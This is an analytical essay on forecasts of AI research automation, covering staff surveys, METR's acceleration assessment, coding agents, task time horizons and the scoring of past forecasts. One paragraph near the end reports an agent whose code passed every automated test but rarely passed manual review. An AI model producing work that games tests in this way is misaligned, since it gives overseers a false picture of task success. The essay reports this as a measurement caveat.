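Anthropic's employees and the public hardly differ about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of employees thought so.

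The questions about people's own work differ in practice, because an engineer and a roofer have different jobs in mind. A fairer comparison for Anthropic's staff is Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI. They expected it to be able to do 40% of their work, which is 12 points above the average for all US workers but 35 points below Anthropic's staff. Occupation and AI use together therefore account for only about a quarter of the 47-point gap.

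Employees' greater access to AI may explain the rest of the gap. They can try models that the company hasn't released, and they have larger budgets for using AI. TecnoAndroid objects that if such access explained the gap, the staff should also have a higher opinion of today's AI. This objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who has watched several generations of models improve may know much more than others about how fast AI is changing, even if they know little more about what it can do now.

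Self-selection and commercial interest, which Field and colleagues' interviewees also mentioned, could produce the same answers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave its staff a reason for optimism. The survey can't separate these explanations because it questioned people only after they had joined. Anthropic could learn more by questioning new employees on their first day and again a year later. If they became more optimistic over the year, that would suggest experience was the cause, although their colleagues' opinions might also have influenced them.

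METR's assessment comes closer to a test, since it let outsiders see inside evidence. Its researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks without payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, but they found one. This suggests that the staff's optimism isn't due only to who takes the job. It doesn't confirm the staff's forecasts for 2030, because faster progress in 2026 could reflect either a temporary spurt or gains that compound. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers write that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure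 what it added up to.

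## Which forecasts have been borne out so far?

METR's evidence from Anthropic is ambiguous, but some forecasts are now old enough to check. Owen's eight interviewees discussed the period up to August 2029, nearly half of which has passed. Some of the dates that survey respondents gave for narrower milestones have also arrived.

### Coding agents came early

The two extreme optimists in Owen's study expected agents to implement and run experiments from a description by 2029. Something close to this seems to have happened at the leading companies about three years early. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that by November 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), the share was in the low single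 digits before February 2025, so the pessimists would have looked right for the first few months after Owen's study.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate its AI research on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By these ratings, AI does at least large chunks of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90% of cases. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026, but isn't fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

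In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* added some independent evidence. It reported on agents that worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves.

The four somewhat optimistic interviewees predicted better assistants but few fully automated tasks. They underestimated how much of the coding AI would do, but they may still be right that few tasks would be fully automated, if that means nobody has to step in. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the work. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI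 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

One of the extreme optimists also thought the model might manage the next big training run. It is too early to judge that part of the forecast. Companies already use AI to give feedback during some training, but people still approve the expensive runs.

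Three of Owen's interviewees worried about the computing power that agents use, but this doesn't seem to have held OpenAI back. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share may still be small if it started out tiny, but the company evidently thinks the agents are worth the computing power they use.

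### How much faster is the research?

The pessimists were wrong about coding if they expected AI to handle only its routine parts. The evidence is much less clear on their more important claim, that research itself would speed up only modestly (by at most 50%, according to one of them).

Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later found a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but its finding covers only well-specified tasks. Pistillo and colleagues add that Anthropic has said it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

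These figures measure different things, because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. A company can also double its pace partly by buying more processors, so METR's result doesn't show that AI doubled anyone's productivity.

The share of work that Claude leads is easy to misread as well. Suppose that it is a share of working hours, and that this work no longer takes any human time. By the formula given earlier for partial automation, research would become

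1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. A gain of 35% is within the pessimist's limit. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also saves time on work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people have to supervise it. OpenAI's research organisation reports that it uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, which is even harder to turn into a speedup. An agent can spend days on attempts that fail.

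If METR is right, the pessimistic forecast already looks too low for Anthropic. But Owen had asked people about their own work, so the forecast could still hold for a graduate student with a small computing budget.

### People still choose most of the questions

All eight interviewees expected engineering to be automated first, and so far they have been right. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over decision-making to AI less than any other part of research. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments, a shift they want governments to monitor. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because Claude can lead a piece of work without deciding whether anyone should do it.

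The two research projects from July 2026 fit the interviewees' forecast closely. The agents managed the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Of the 12 coauthors who made predictions before the experiments, seven named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and only one named execution. Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly.

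Recent results suggest that AI can do more kinds of research work than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In another Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left for a person was to set the direction. Both results come from Anthropic itself, but if outsiders can reproduce them, they will be evidence against the view of some interviewees that deep reasoning and novelty are lasting obstacles.

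### A trend that was too slow

METR's task-length measurements can also be compared with an earlier forecast. METR gives a model tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50% (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

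In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and METR's long-run trend had horizons doubling every seven months. Extending that trend by a year would have predicted a horizon of about 3.3 hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours. METR had warned from the start that progress might have sped up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. Even that rate would have predicted only about ten or eleven hours by March 2026.

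METR can't say how far above 16 hours the newest models' time horizons are, because it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at almost every task in the test, the fitted curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, so the result depends mainly on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

Because of this limit, at least one forecast can't be checked with METR's tasks. One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to complete 40-hour tasks by spring 2027. Anthropic has already reported a 40-hour horizon for Mythos Preview, based on a comparison with human researchers. If that is equivalent to METR's measure, the forecast came true a year early.

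### Why a benchmark can't settle a forecast about jobs

LEAP's panellists also expected slower progress than has occurred. GPT-5.2's early score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was more than twice their median forecast for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

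A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the coding test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2's score of 33% therefore means it solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% means about two. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that any leading model had solved from three to five. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but only by about three problems.

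On questions like this, underestimates of progress also tend to show up before overestimates. If experts expected AI to reach a score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, their forecast was clearly too slow. Nobody can be sure that AI has missed the 2030 date until the end of that year. The forecasts that resolve early will therefore include too many that underestimated progress. The same caution applies to an example from mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up, AI solved it 24 years before the forecast date.

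Mathematicians can check proofs and computers can test programs, but much of a researcher's work has no such check. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). A benchmark that relied only on the tests would have counted this code as a success. Today's agents are much better, but any score based on automatic tests still has this problem.

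In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, and benchmark designers need checkable answers too. Benchmarks therefore probably exaggerate how fast AI is learning to do a whole research job, though they are still useful evidence about the engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's time.

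### What one missed date can show

The oldest dated forecasts are about much broader milestones, which were not reached by the dates given. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a combined forecast from the first ESPAI round of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025.

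If an event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance, because that forecaster also expected it not to happen. Suppose one forecaster gave the event a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, and you trusted them equally beforehand. The first gave a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen and the second gave 99%, so if it doesn't happen, you should favour the second by only 52% to 48%. If it does happen, you should favour the first by 91% to 9%.

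A single event can count heavily against a confident forecast. Before the July 2026 experiments, one coauthor gave the agent a 95% chance of producing a paper that the original researchers would review favourably, and two others gave it 10% or less. A rejection was therefore at least 18 times as likely under the two lower forecasts as under the 95% forecast. The 95% forecaster might still have been unlucky, and the second rejection adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same kind of agent worked on both questions.

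Judging a survey fairly takes many resolved forecasts. Levermore (2023) checked 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 ESPAI round and judged that AI had reached ten by February 2023. The respondents' probabilities implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

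| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As respondents gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26–0.27 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as short | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

The respondents had some idea of how fast AI would progress and which tasks it would learn first, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and games. Respondents had given an even chance that AI would write good Python code within ten years, and he judged that it could after six and a half. They had expected a laundry-folding robot within five and a half years, but it was late. Research automation depends far more on code than on household robots, so the forecasts were probably too late for the abilities that matter most to it.

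Levermore judged for himself which milestones AI had reached, and he thought the true number could be anywhere from seven to 15. His assessment ended just before GPT-4 came out. For example, he judged that AI had not yet reached the milestone for writing high school essays. The 2016 respondents' combined forecast for that milestone did not reach 50% until 2026. Few people would now deny that AI can write a good high school essay, so it probably reached the milestone earlier than forecast.

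The choice of questions can also change a score. An earlier analysis gave the combined forecasts on Metaculus a Brier score of 0.237 for AI questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* argues that this analysis covered only a small subset of the relevant questions. It considers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, and finds that the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

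### Are dates or probabilities more accurate?

Milestones with known outcomes could show which of the two question formats to trust. In 2018, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote that earlier research gave "no clear guidance" on this, and the ESPAI team still didn't know after the 2023 round.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a later survey in which AI researchers and members of the public forecast when AI would have experiences of its own. Some gave dates and others gave probabilities, and the median forecasts didn't differ significantly between the two groups. However, people who gave dates couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. The survey doesn't show which group was more accurate either, because nobody can yet say when AI will have experiences, or perhaps even whether it has them now.

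Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers because the shortest period in the fixed-years format, ten years, wasn't over in 2023. It ended in mid-2026, so the ten-year answers can now be scored, though nobody appears to have published the results.

Comparing the two groups' scores would be less informative than the number of milestones, 32, suggests. For 15 of them, the median fixed-probabilities answer put the 50% date at exactly ten years, perhaps because ten is a round number. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens (lower is better), so whether the fixed-years group did better on those milestones would depend only on whether its forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. For example, its median chance for a top-forty song within ten years was 27.5%, which scores 0.08 if AI couldn't write one by mid-2026 and 0.53 if it could.

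Levermore compared fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers for ten milestones. The fixed-years answers implied later dates for five of them, earlier dates for two and the same dates for three. Two of the five with later dates were transcribing speech and explaining moves in a game. He judged that AI could already do both by 2023, so the fixed-probabilities answers were closer on those two tasks.

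That is only slight evidence for the fixed-probabilities format, because the milestones aren't independent. The same advances in language models brought several of them forward. In a decade of fast progress, whichever format produces earlier dates will look more accurate on most tasks. If progress slows over the next ten years, the format that produces later dates could look more accurate by just as much.
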